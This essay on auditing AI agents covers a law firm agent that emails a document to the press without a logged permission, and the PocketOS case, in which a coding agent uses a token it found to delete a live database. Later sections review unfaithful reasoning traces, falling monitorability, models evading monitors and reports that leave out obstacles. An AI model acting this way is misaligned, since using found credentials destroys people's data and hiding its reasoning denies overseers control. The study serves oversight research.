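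The firm's agent can read, summarise and email the documents in one folder. Its task involves a single outside lawyer. On 6 March 2026, its chat window logs a confirmation under the account of a user called Alvarez, and the agent then emails an attachment to a press address. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs the delivery. The firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions and keeps its own log of them, has no record of a permission for this email. Whether a person "approved" the email depends on what the firm meant by that word.

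### Rewriting the firm's statement

Zhao calls a claim *auditable* if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes each one, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A claim like "Our agent is safe" does not meet these conditions. Zhao borrows the approach from established practice. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, practitioners check that suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before they accept a job.

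The firm's sentence contains none of the four elements, so Zhao adds them. The rewritten policy refers to a file's *hash*, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does.

| Element | The firm's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant from the authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email |
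| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log; the authorisation server's log of grants; the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | One email that broke P-7 contradicts the claim. Proof that the records cover every such email, and that each one complied, supports it. Otherwise the claim is undecidable |

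The new claim is narrower than the old one. It leaves out emails without attachments, so it would still be true if an agent pasted a confidential document into the body of such an email. A person may approve several documents for one recipient at once, but permissions the agent obtained on its own behalf do not count.

A court would normally interpret the authority, but here the firm does much of that alone. A judge might ask how a customer would have understood "every external email", while the firm can choose a meaning that is easy to satisfy. Zhao's safeguard is that the firm must commit to a meaning before the check. Zhao also advises firms to write the claim in this form before publishing it, which would let customers see how narrow it is.

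The decision rule also protects the firm when records are incomplete. P-7 is broken when a grant is missing, but a grant can be missing from the log because nobody gave it or because somebody lost the entry. An auditor may therefore report a violation only if the log that should contain the grant is complete for the relevant period. If a necessary record is unavailable, the auditor reports the claim as undecidable and names the record.

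### How a grant differs from a click

P-7 relies on a method of issuing permissions described in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Engineers from companies including Amazon's cloud business, Okta and OpenAI wrote the draft, and an IETF working group has since taken it over. It is still work in progress and creates no legal duty.

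The draft applies OAuth, the widely used system that lets one application use a person's account at another without learning the password. The agent sends the user to the authorisation server's own page, where the user signs in and approves or refuses the request. If the user approves, the server gives the agent a code. The agent proves its identity to the server and exchanges the code for an *access token*, a digital pass that states what the agent may do. The agent presents the token to the mail system or other service, which checks it before acting. The language model inside the agent must never have access to these credentials, since an attacker could hide instructions in a document and trick the model into revealing them.

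In the token format that Kasselman and colleagues describe, one field identifies the agent and another identifies the user it acts for. South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that services today often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own, so an investigator can't tell which of the two acted. South wants agents to stop impersonating users in this way and to act under *delegation*, with credentials that identify both. The token can do this with an "actor" field that names the agent alongside the person who gave it authority. For the price offer, such a token would have shown that the office agent sent the email and whose permission it was using.

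The confirmation in the chat window is much weaker evidence, because the agent's own software displays the question, receives the answer and writes the log entry. If the software has a fault or an attacker controls it, the log may contain a confirmation that nobody gave. Kasselman and colleagues write in their draft that such interactions "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and require the agent to tie them to a grant from the authorisation server. For example, the server can send a request to an app on the user's phone, where the user answers it. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing standard for this suits requests at the start of a task better than questions that come up halfway through.

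Even a genuine grant may be too broad to satisfy P-7. For example, a token might let the agent send any email for Alvarez all morning. The mail system would accept the token, but the token would not show that Alvarez had approved sending this attachment to this recipient. P-7 therefore requires the grant to specify both the attachment and the recipient, much as signed payment mandates tie a shopper's consent to a particular purchase.

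None of this determines which permissions the agent should request. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to receive its task in ordinary language and work out what access it needs, but they leave the method out of their draft. For the office agent, somebody or something has to turn "help the directors with their correspondence" into a request to send one price list to one buyer. If a person reviews that request, that person makes the authority call, but if the server approves it automatically under a general rule, the difficult decision falls to whoever wrote the rule.

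### Five states of the evidence

Zhao considers the March claim under five states of the evidence, labelled A to E. In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lists the tools it may call. The configuration includes an approval step but doesn't limit the addresses the agent may write to, although the task involves one lawyer. The firm could add a limit the same day, but the configuration doesn't record what the agent sent, so the claim about March is undecidable.

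State B concerns a single email on 4 March for which all three logs agree. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that Alvarez approved a grant for a specific recipient and attachment. The agent logged the email three seconds later and cited that grant. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, to the same recipient and with a matching hash that it had calculated itself. This email complied with P-7. To support the claim for the whole month, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

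The press email of 6 March is state C. The gateway's log and the agent's log both show that the agent sent it. The agent's log contains the confirmation under Alvarez's account but cites no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers the email. This one exception contradicts the claim that every email complied. It shows only that the firm lacks the kind of approval its own policy requires, and Alvarez may still have wanted the email to go out.

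In state D, the agent's entry for another email cites no grant and lacks the reference number that would link it to entries in the other logs. The server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. A person may have approved the email properly, so the auditor must call the case undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failing. This is fair to a firm that lost the log by accident, but it also helps a firm that wants the log to stay lost. A court can sometimes hold the loss of evidence against the party that should have kept it. Zhao's rule has no equivalent, and Zhao leaves open whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation.

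In State E, the agent's log passes every technical check for tampering. However, it lists three external emails with attachments, and the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The server has no grant matching the fourth. The agent may have sent that email by a route it didn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Because the auditor can't establish that the agent sent the email, State E is also undecidable until the firm finds another record that identifies the sender.

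None of the five states is enough to support the claim for March. To support it, a firm needs complete gateway and server logs for the month, a match for every delivery, and no exceptions.

### Why support needs more evidence than contradiction

Zhao explains this imbalance with a simple model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may omit actions but never invents them. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their logs.

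Two different versions of March could produce the same log. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves that email out of its log. The firm's claim is true in the first version and false in the second. An auditor with only this log could be wrong in answering either "supported" or "contradicted", so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

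To prove that a person approved every email, an auditor first needs an independent record of the agent's actions. Without one, the auditor can't rule out an unauthorised email that left no trace in any record the auditor can trust. The gateway's log provides this record if every external email has to pass through the gateway. The auditor compares it with the agent's log, looking for deliveries the agent didn't log and for logged emails that never went out. Accountants do something similar when they trace confirmations from outsiders into a company's books. The problem is worse with agents because, by default, only the agent's own log records each action.

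The second condition is that the approval covers the details that determine the action's effect, which programmers call its *arguments*. Suppose the server's log shows only that Alvarez allowed the agent to send emails that morning. The log would be the same whether Alvarez had approved the attachment or had never heard of it. Since P-7 requires approval of the recipient and the attachment, an independent record must show approval of both.

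The third condition separates two properties of a log that are easy to confuse. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed the entries, and *completeness* means that every relevant event has one. The usual tools for protecting logs provide only integrity, as their construction shows. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, another IETF draft, proposes a format in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it:

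prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N − 1))

In a *hash chain*, each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it, calculated with a standard method such as SHA-256. If someone changes the recipient in entry 40, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. A *digital signature* adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Someone who controls both the log and the key can still rewrite entry 40 and recalculate everything after it. Zhao therefore recommends that an outside party keep a *checkpoint*, a copy of the chain's hash from a known moment, which would expose the rewriting.

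Neither tool can reveal an email that never had an entry. If the agent sends an email after writing entry 40 and does not log it, entry 41 still contains the correct hash of entry 40, every signature is valid, and the outside checkpoint matches. Zhao reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Zhao's model rules out fabricated entries, so real logs can be misleading in more ways than the model allows.

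The model's standard for independence is also loose. In the example, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the gateway log. That may be enough for a manager who wants to check on the agent's team, but an outsider in a dispute with the firm would receive all three records from her opponent. The recipient's mail server might have a useful record of its own, but only the firm has records of the grants. The model also assumes that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's owner. A forger who only imitates the sales director in an email can't create a grant under P-7, which is an improvement over the price-offer case, but a thief with the director's login still could.

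### What the draft standards would record

Standards bodies have begun to work on agent records. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) drafted the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on questions including how to authorise and audit agents and how to stop parties from later denying what they did.

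The IETF draft on authorisation is more specific. It requires logs that reveal tampering and record at least the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the resource, the requested action and the decision on it, the time and a reference number, any risk assessment that affected the decision, and any later withdrawal of permission. Zhao points out that this list omits the action's arguments. A log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to send an email and that the server allowed it, without recording the recipient. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, does advise developers to log such details. A July 2026 NIST draft on documentation covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later, so it has no field for an approval step.

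Sharif's format also marks whether the software wrote an entry before or after the action, because an entry written afterwards can't prove that a check took place first. For agents with stronger verified identities, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log. To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of an action's inputs instead of the inputs themselves. An auditor who already has the email's details could confirm that they match the log, but could not read the recipient's name from it. The firm would have to keep the original data in a separate system with restricted access. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but it doesn't settle these choices either.

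### Five requirements for an audit

One missing field, such as the recipient, can make a policy impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that Zhao co-wrote, proves this for policies that a machine can evaluate from a fixed set of fields. If a required field appears in none of the relevant entries, compliance is "undecidable", whatever else the log contains. A log without recipients therefore could not show that the agent followed P-7, however many entries it had. The researchers admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that whoever designs the log decides which disputes it can later help to settle.

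The paper sets out five properties that an agent's records need before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict.

| Property | The auditor's question | How an email log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent sent an email but omits the recipient |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
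| Policy checkability | Can I tell whether the action complied? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the agent that sent the email but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | Staff can change entries without leaving a trace |

Lifecycle coverage means logging earlier attempts as well as the final email. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text, and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of only the final email would show a routine, approved action. If the log includes the first attempt, an auditor can ask whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule, and whether the approver knew about the first version.

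The paper gives three sets of measurements, all made with the group's own tools. The first comes from a program that checks an agent's code for security faults without running it. In six prominent open-source projects, it reported 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. The researchers treat these results as indirect evidence, since software that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That inference is reasonable, but the total is a weak measure of the number of real faults. Only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence class. When the group used a later version on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw gives its extensions wide powers on purpose.

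Checking an agent's configuration for excessive permissions, the problem in state A, also gives uncertain results. Zhao reports a test on 1,187 configurations that scored detection methods from 0 to 1, with deductions for both misses and false alarms. A set of rules based on OWASP's guidance scored 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration as excessive.

The second set of measurements concerns delay, and the evidence here is stronger. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before the agent carries it out, allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls were delayed by no more than about 23 milliseconds. Language models typically take between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice. Delay is therefore a poor reason to keep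 no records, although the test didn't measure the cost of storing them or of paying people to read them.

The third set concerns lost logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly alters a model's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six cooperating agents, the method correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the *tokens*, the words and word fragments in which models process text. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it scored only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent at identifying agents, against 0 to 4.2 per cent for the alternatives. A firm might use such results as a lead, but they would be poor evidence against any particular agent. The method also can't recover an approval, so it might help show which agent drafted the press email but not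 whether Alvarez had agreed to send it.

The group has not yet combined these parts. Nian and colleagues did not completely audit a working system, and they studied no commercial agents. Zhao has proposed, but not run, a proper test of the March method, in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reached the right verdict.

### Blocking an action or auditing it later

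One objection to audit trails is that stopping a bad action matters more than explaining it afterwards. The March case supports this objection. If the mail gateway had checked for a valid grant before delivering each email, the press email would not have left the firm, and nobody would have had to establish what happened or decide who should pay. An audit that correctly reports "contradicted" in April does not help the client whose document has already reached a newspaper.

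Nian and colleagues agree that blocking matters a great deal but argue that audit is still necessary. Someone has to be able to explain why the system blocked one action and allowed another, and a person who overrides a block should leave a record. They also argue that the two methods support each other, because a program that checks each action before it happens is well placed to record it. Aegis, which does both, stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set but wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. At that rate, an agent that makes thousands of calls a day would produce dozens of mistaken flags, and the firm would need records to find and correct them.

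For a rule like P-7, it is better to enforce the rule at the gateway and use audit to check that the gateway works. Zhao also recommends this, and lists a gateway check before delivery among the firm's next steps. But a gateway can only enforce rules that a machine can apply. A program can check whether a grant names a recipient, but it can't reliably apply a rule such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer", and the paper's formal results don't cover such rules. Many authority calls are like this, including whether helping with correspondence extends to sending prices. A gateway would have to let such emails through, stop them all, or ask a person.

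South expects that users will face thousands of approval requests as agents multiply and will start approving them by reflex. Zhao raises the same concern and prefers one approval for a clearly defined batch, which an auditor can still check against the grant. Batching reduces the number of decisions, but each one covers more and gives the person more documents to read.

### What the approver understood and who is responsible

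Zhao lists two questions that even complete logs would leave open. One is what Alvarez understood or intended. In state B, the server's log shows that Alvarez approved a named recipient and a particular file at 10:02:11. It doesn't show whether Alvarez had opened the file, knew who the recipient was, or was clearing a queue of requests before a meeting. A grant is much better evidence of approval than a click, but hardly better evidence of what the person had in mind. A court could question Alvarez and compare the answers with other emails and colleagues' accounts.

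The other question is who bears legal responsibility. Nian and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the chain of software and people behind an action, from the tool that carried it out back to the person who started the task. A judge who had that chain would know whom to question, but would still have to decide who was at fault and who should pay.

The verdict on the press email likewise covers only whether the email complied with P-7. If Alvarez did click to confirm, and had the power to release the document, the agent could reasonably have taken the click as permission. It may then have had actual authority to send the email, even though the email broke the firm's policy. The answer might be different if the firm had told its staff that only the authorisation server could give permission. Zhao asks when, if ever, a confirmation like this should carry legal weight, and leaves the question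 open.

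## The PocketOS deletion and whether an agent's stated reasons can be trusted

Even complete logs would not have shown what Alvarez understood when approving an email. Logs can also omit an agent's reasons for its actions. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a small company's main database, and when the company asked it why, it wrote a detailed list of the rules it had broken. Nobody disputed the deletion, but it is much less clear how far anyone judging an authority call can rely on a model's written account of its reasons.

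### Nine seconds on 24 April

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent was working in the company's *staging environment*, a test version of the software that customers don't use. The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS stored its data with the cloud provider Railway.

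Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts the deletion as PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it. The agent hit a credential problem in the staging environment and decided to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a unit of cloud storage. In a file unrelated to its task, it found an *API token*, a code that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. The agent sent Railway one request with this token, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the recent backups.

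Most of these details come from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. But Railway confirmed the central ones a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but that it had found the token on the user's machine and made a valid request, which Railway's system carried out at once. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it covered the aftermath in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

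### What the token allowed and what PocketOS had permitted

NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) reports that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its sites. But the token covered the whole Railway account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and it supports OAuth. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the work required.

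Railway's system therefore received a valid credential and a request within its powers. It treated the request like one from an automated script and did not ask for confirmation. The token did not record why PocketOS had created it, whereas a grant under the email policy P-7 would have named the particular item and the person who approved the action.

Whether PocketOS permitted the deletion is a separate question, and Crane has a good case that it did not. The agent had a routine task in the test environment, and Crane said he had configured it with explicit safety rules. When some people online replied that he had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", as Information Age reported. An employee who finds the key to the archive in a colleague's drawer does not thereby have permission to empty the archive. A coding agent may well have implied authority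 to use some of the credentials stored on a developer's machine, since it often can't do its work without them, but that authority would hardly extend to using a token meant for web addresses to destroy storage.

His answer is weaker on care. PocketOS let an agent run commands on a machine where a token with full access was stored in an ordinary file. A court dividing the loss could count this against the company, even though it doesn't mean PocketOS wanted the deletion.

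### The recovery and the loss that remained

Euronews (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at car rental lots where the staff had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had a full backup from three months earlier, and its staff began rebuilding the later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps separate off-site backups in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. The agent's request had also set off the deletion of the ordinary backups, so Railway's interface showed them as unavailable.

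Railway then gave customers 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through its API, as they already could for deletions made through its website. Railway (2026) announced the change in a notice of 1 May and said that it had made it after seeing an AI agent delete a production database. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April. In a thread on Railway's support site, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told that customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as the documentation said.

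This repair was sensible and much quicker than a court judgment, and it protects every Railway customer. But Railway chose what to fix, and the fix did not settle who should pay for the outage. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted its lawyers and was documenting everything. No lawsuit, settlement or compensation has become public since. The recovery removed the largest part of the loss, but PocketOS and its customers seem to have borne the cost of the outage and the emergency work. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and called Railway's failings arguably worse. A claim against either company would probably have begun with that company's contract terms.

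### The agent's account of what it had done

After the deletion, PocketOS's engineers confronted the agent in its chat window. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. It said that it had acted on its own initiative to fix the credential problem, when it should have asked first or looked for a non-destructive solution. It also said that it had guessed instead of checking and had not read Railway's documentation. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) mistakenly presented some of the agent's first-person sentences as Crane's statements about himself.

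An investigator can check most of this account without trusting the agent at all.

| The agent's statement | Evidence that could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked it to delete anything | The task instructions and the chat history |
| It broke the rules it had been given | The project's configuration file |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | An action log that lists every page and file it opened |
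| It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | No action log; a reasoning trace from before the deletion might mention it |

The last statement bears most directly on the authority call, because it concerns what the agent thought it was doing, but it also has the least support. A language model generates each piece of text from the text that precedes it. When PocketOS asked for an explanation, that text presumably included the rules, the agent's commands and the news that the live database was gone. A capable model that had never touched the database could have written much the same confession from the same conversation.

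An agent's reasoning trace is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation written afterward, because only the trace could have affected the action. The trace comes first and becomes part of the text from which the model produces the action. Press accounts of the PocketOS deletion, however, quote only the agent's later explanation.

Even a trace is not a direct record of what caused a decision. The model reaches its decision through a very large number of calculations across its network, and the trace is a short text that those calculations also produce. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that take part in the model's computation from those that mainly justify an answer it has already reached. The two can look alike on the page. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, explanations given on request are unlikely to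 come from genuine introspection, and asking a model to explain a prediction can change the prediction.

Some evidence suggests that newer models give less complete accounts of their work. In its November 2026 safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI reported that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on a task. The blogger thezvi quotes the documentation at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. By contrast, if the PocketOS agent's account was inaccurate, it was because the agent admitted too much.

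### Experiments with planted hints

Because researchers can't observe a model's true reasons directly, they plant a reason and check whether the model's trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. In one version, the model saw worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, and this pattern biased its later answers. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) summarises the result as showing that features planted in the prompt could bias the reasoning, so a model's stated reasons do not always produce its prediction. Those models reasoned step by step because the prompt told them to. Later *reasoning models* are trained to work through problems in text before they answer, which might have made their traces more faithful.

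Anthropic tested two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in April 2025. The researchers recorded a model's answer to a test question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to some answer. If the model changed its answer to follow the hint, they checked whether it mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a survey of the research in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

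Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the basic test on three smaller models with three kinds of hint. The first said that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, say, B, the second gave the answer in a line of metadata, and the third marked the suggested option with black squares. For every combination of model, question set and kind of hint, when the hint changed the model's answer, at least 80 per cent of the traces did not mention the hint. With the metadata and the squares, nearly all the traces omitted it.

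The professor hint resembles an authority call. An unverified statement attributed to someone important changes what the model does, and the trace usually doesn't mention it. In the price-offer case, the office agent might write in its trace that the buyer is an established customer and that the prices look current. If the sales director's name at the top of the message changed the agent's decision, the trace would omit the point a judge would want to examine. A provenance record would still prove that the agent received the message, but not how the message affected its decision.

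### Incomplete traces and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace may leave out the hint and still describe real steps in the reasoning, because a short text can't mention everything that influenced a decision. They therefore do not think their 80 per cent figure shows that the traces are false. They tried several ways to distinguish omission from falsehood.

In one method, the researchers took traces that had failed the hint test, replaced the whole text with three dots and asked the model for the answer again. If the answer changed, the trace had influenced the original answer. This happened in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent for one model with the black squares. In the other method, they made the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. By that measure, at least half of the testable traces from one Llama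 model contained a step that affected the answer, whichever questions and hints the researchers used. The two methods ranked the models differently, so neither is definitive.

The researchers also generated many traces for the same question. If a model leaves out the hint merely because it has to be selective, some of its other attempts should include it. With the professor hint, one of Google's small Gemma models mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts about 90 per cent of the time, while the two Llama models stayed below 50 per cent. Much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint may therefore be incompleteness, but extra attempts hardly increased mentions of the metadata and squares hints. An investigator of a real incident has only the one trace the agent wrote at the time.

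A trace or explanation can be useful without being complete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models yes-or-no problems, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then had to predict its answer to a slightly different problem, for instance a patient of another age, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

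NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for *normalised simulatability gain*. If the observers are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the score is 0.3. Explanations that add nothing score 0, and ones that mislead on balance score below 0. Across 7,000 pairs of problems, all 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.365. The best model's explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The results were similar when the observers read reasoning traces instead.

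The explanations also outperformed those written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model knows something about its decisions that a reader of the transcript does not. It does not show that the PocketOS confession can be trusted, because the explanations in the experiment accompanied ordinary answers, while the agent wrote its confession after the deletion, in reply to people who already knew that it had gone wrong.

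Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For the leading models the figure was around 7 per cent. In one problem a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have expected the car to go straight on both times, and could not have told from the wording that this was wrong.

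Training can make a model's explanations more faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), models fine-tuned on examples struggled to name factors they had correctly identified as influential, even when prompted to explain their decisions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, taught them to disclose such factors more reliably. The correlation between what drove their decisions and what they wrote reached 0.664, where 1 would be a perfect match. A company that wants its agent's traces to count as evidence could train for this, but an outsider would have to trust the company's account of the training or test the result.

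### Why traces may be getting less informative

Several researchers who study these failures still want to keep and use traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) called traces a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but training could make them less informative, as could new designs in which the model reasons in numbers instead of words. The paper left open how good a trace must be before anyone can depend on it.

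*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned this into two measurements. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the trace, and *coverage* is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same result. Another language model graded the traces. Several leading models of the time did well on both measures on difficult benchmarks. The researchers note that these measurements describe models under normal conditions and do not replace tests of models that try to evade scrutiny.

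Researchers now usually talk about *monitorability*, which is how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This idea is broader and more practical than faithfulness, because a trace can be wrong about how the model reached a decision and still contain enough for someone to notice that the agent is about to delete a volume.

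In a November 2026 OpenAI report, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues studied what makes this kind of oversight easier or harder. They used two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing out any reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes in its reasoning trace. Better basic training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over the trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable.

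The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion on 2 December from pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the limit was about 6 minutes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. More often than earlier models, they also got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave out such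 content in ordinary use.

An authority call such as deciding whether a found token may be used, or whether a director's email justifies sending prices, takes a person a few seconds or minutes. If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down, it can make most authority calls that way too. A trace that never mentions permission is therefore weak evidence that permission played no part. AISI expects traces to help most when an agent can't do something without long reasoning, which ordinary office decisions rarely need.

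Reading the trace can make an auditor miss more violations. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation for the drop, so this single result doesn't establish a general rule. Related models may share blind spots, or a plausible reason may lead a checker to excuse an action that it would have flagged if it had seen the action alone. Other tests, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found cases in which the trace exposed problems that the actions alone did not. A cautious auditor would judge the actions first and read the agent's reasons afterwards.

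### Which disputes depend on the agent's reasons

An unreliable trace does more harm on some legal questions than on others. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the third party could reasonably conclude from it. The buyer who receives the price offer never sees the office agent's reasoning, so even a faithful trace would not help establish apparent authority.

Railway was the third party in the PocketOS case. If Railway argued that it was entitled to treat the request as its customer's own, a court would look first at the contract and then at PocketOS's conduct. PocketOS had created a token with full powers. But Railway's process had made those powers easy to overlook, and its website was designed on the basis that a customer might regret the same deletion within 48 hours. The two sides could therefore dispute whether Railway could reasonably take a bare token as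 permission to destroy a live database, and neither would need to know why the agent sent the request.

Actual authority depends on whether the agent reasonably believed that the principal wanted the action, and a trace could help most here. The agent must have held that belief, and the belief must have been reasonable given what the principal had communicated. A trace bears mainly on the first requirement. The evidence for the second is the instructions, rules and earlier messages, all of which the provenance record can supply.

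Before the deletion, the PocketOS agent might have written a trace reasoning that the volume belonged to the test environment and that clearing it was part of the repair. Or it might have noted that the rules forbade the deletion and gone ahead because that was the quickest fix. On Crane's account of the rules, the agent would have lacked authority in either case, because no reasonable reader would have thought the rules allowed an unrequested deletion with a borrowed token. That would be true whether or not the trace was faithful.

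The two traces would matter for other purposes. The first would point to Railway's failure to separate test storage from live storage, and to what PocketOS had told the agent about the difference. The second would point to the model's training or to how Cursor presented the rules to it. A court dividing responsibility among the companies would want to know which trace was accurate, and engineers who believed a false one might repair the wrong thing.

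Traces matter most to the question of authority when the instructions are unclear, as with the price offer. If the agent wrote that the director had sent a similar price list to the same buyer the week before, an investigator could look for that message. Finding it would be evidence that the agent held this belief and that the belief was reasonable. If no such message existed, the trace would have revealed a mistake that no action log would show. In either case, the trace is valuable because investigators can check it against other records. If the agent wrote only that the request "seems legitimate", they have nothing to check, and a court should give the trace little weight.

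If courts adopt the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose for AI, the first part of the test would largely no longer apply. A firm could not excuse a reckless act by producing a trace in which the agent states good intentions.

### Cross-examining a witness and rerunning an agent

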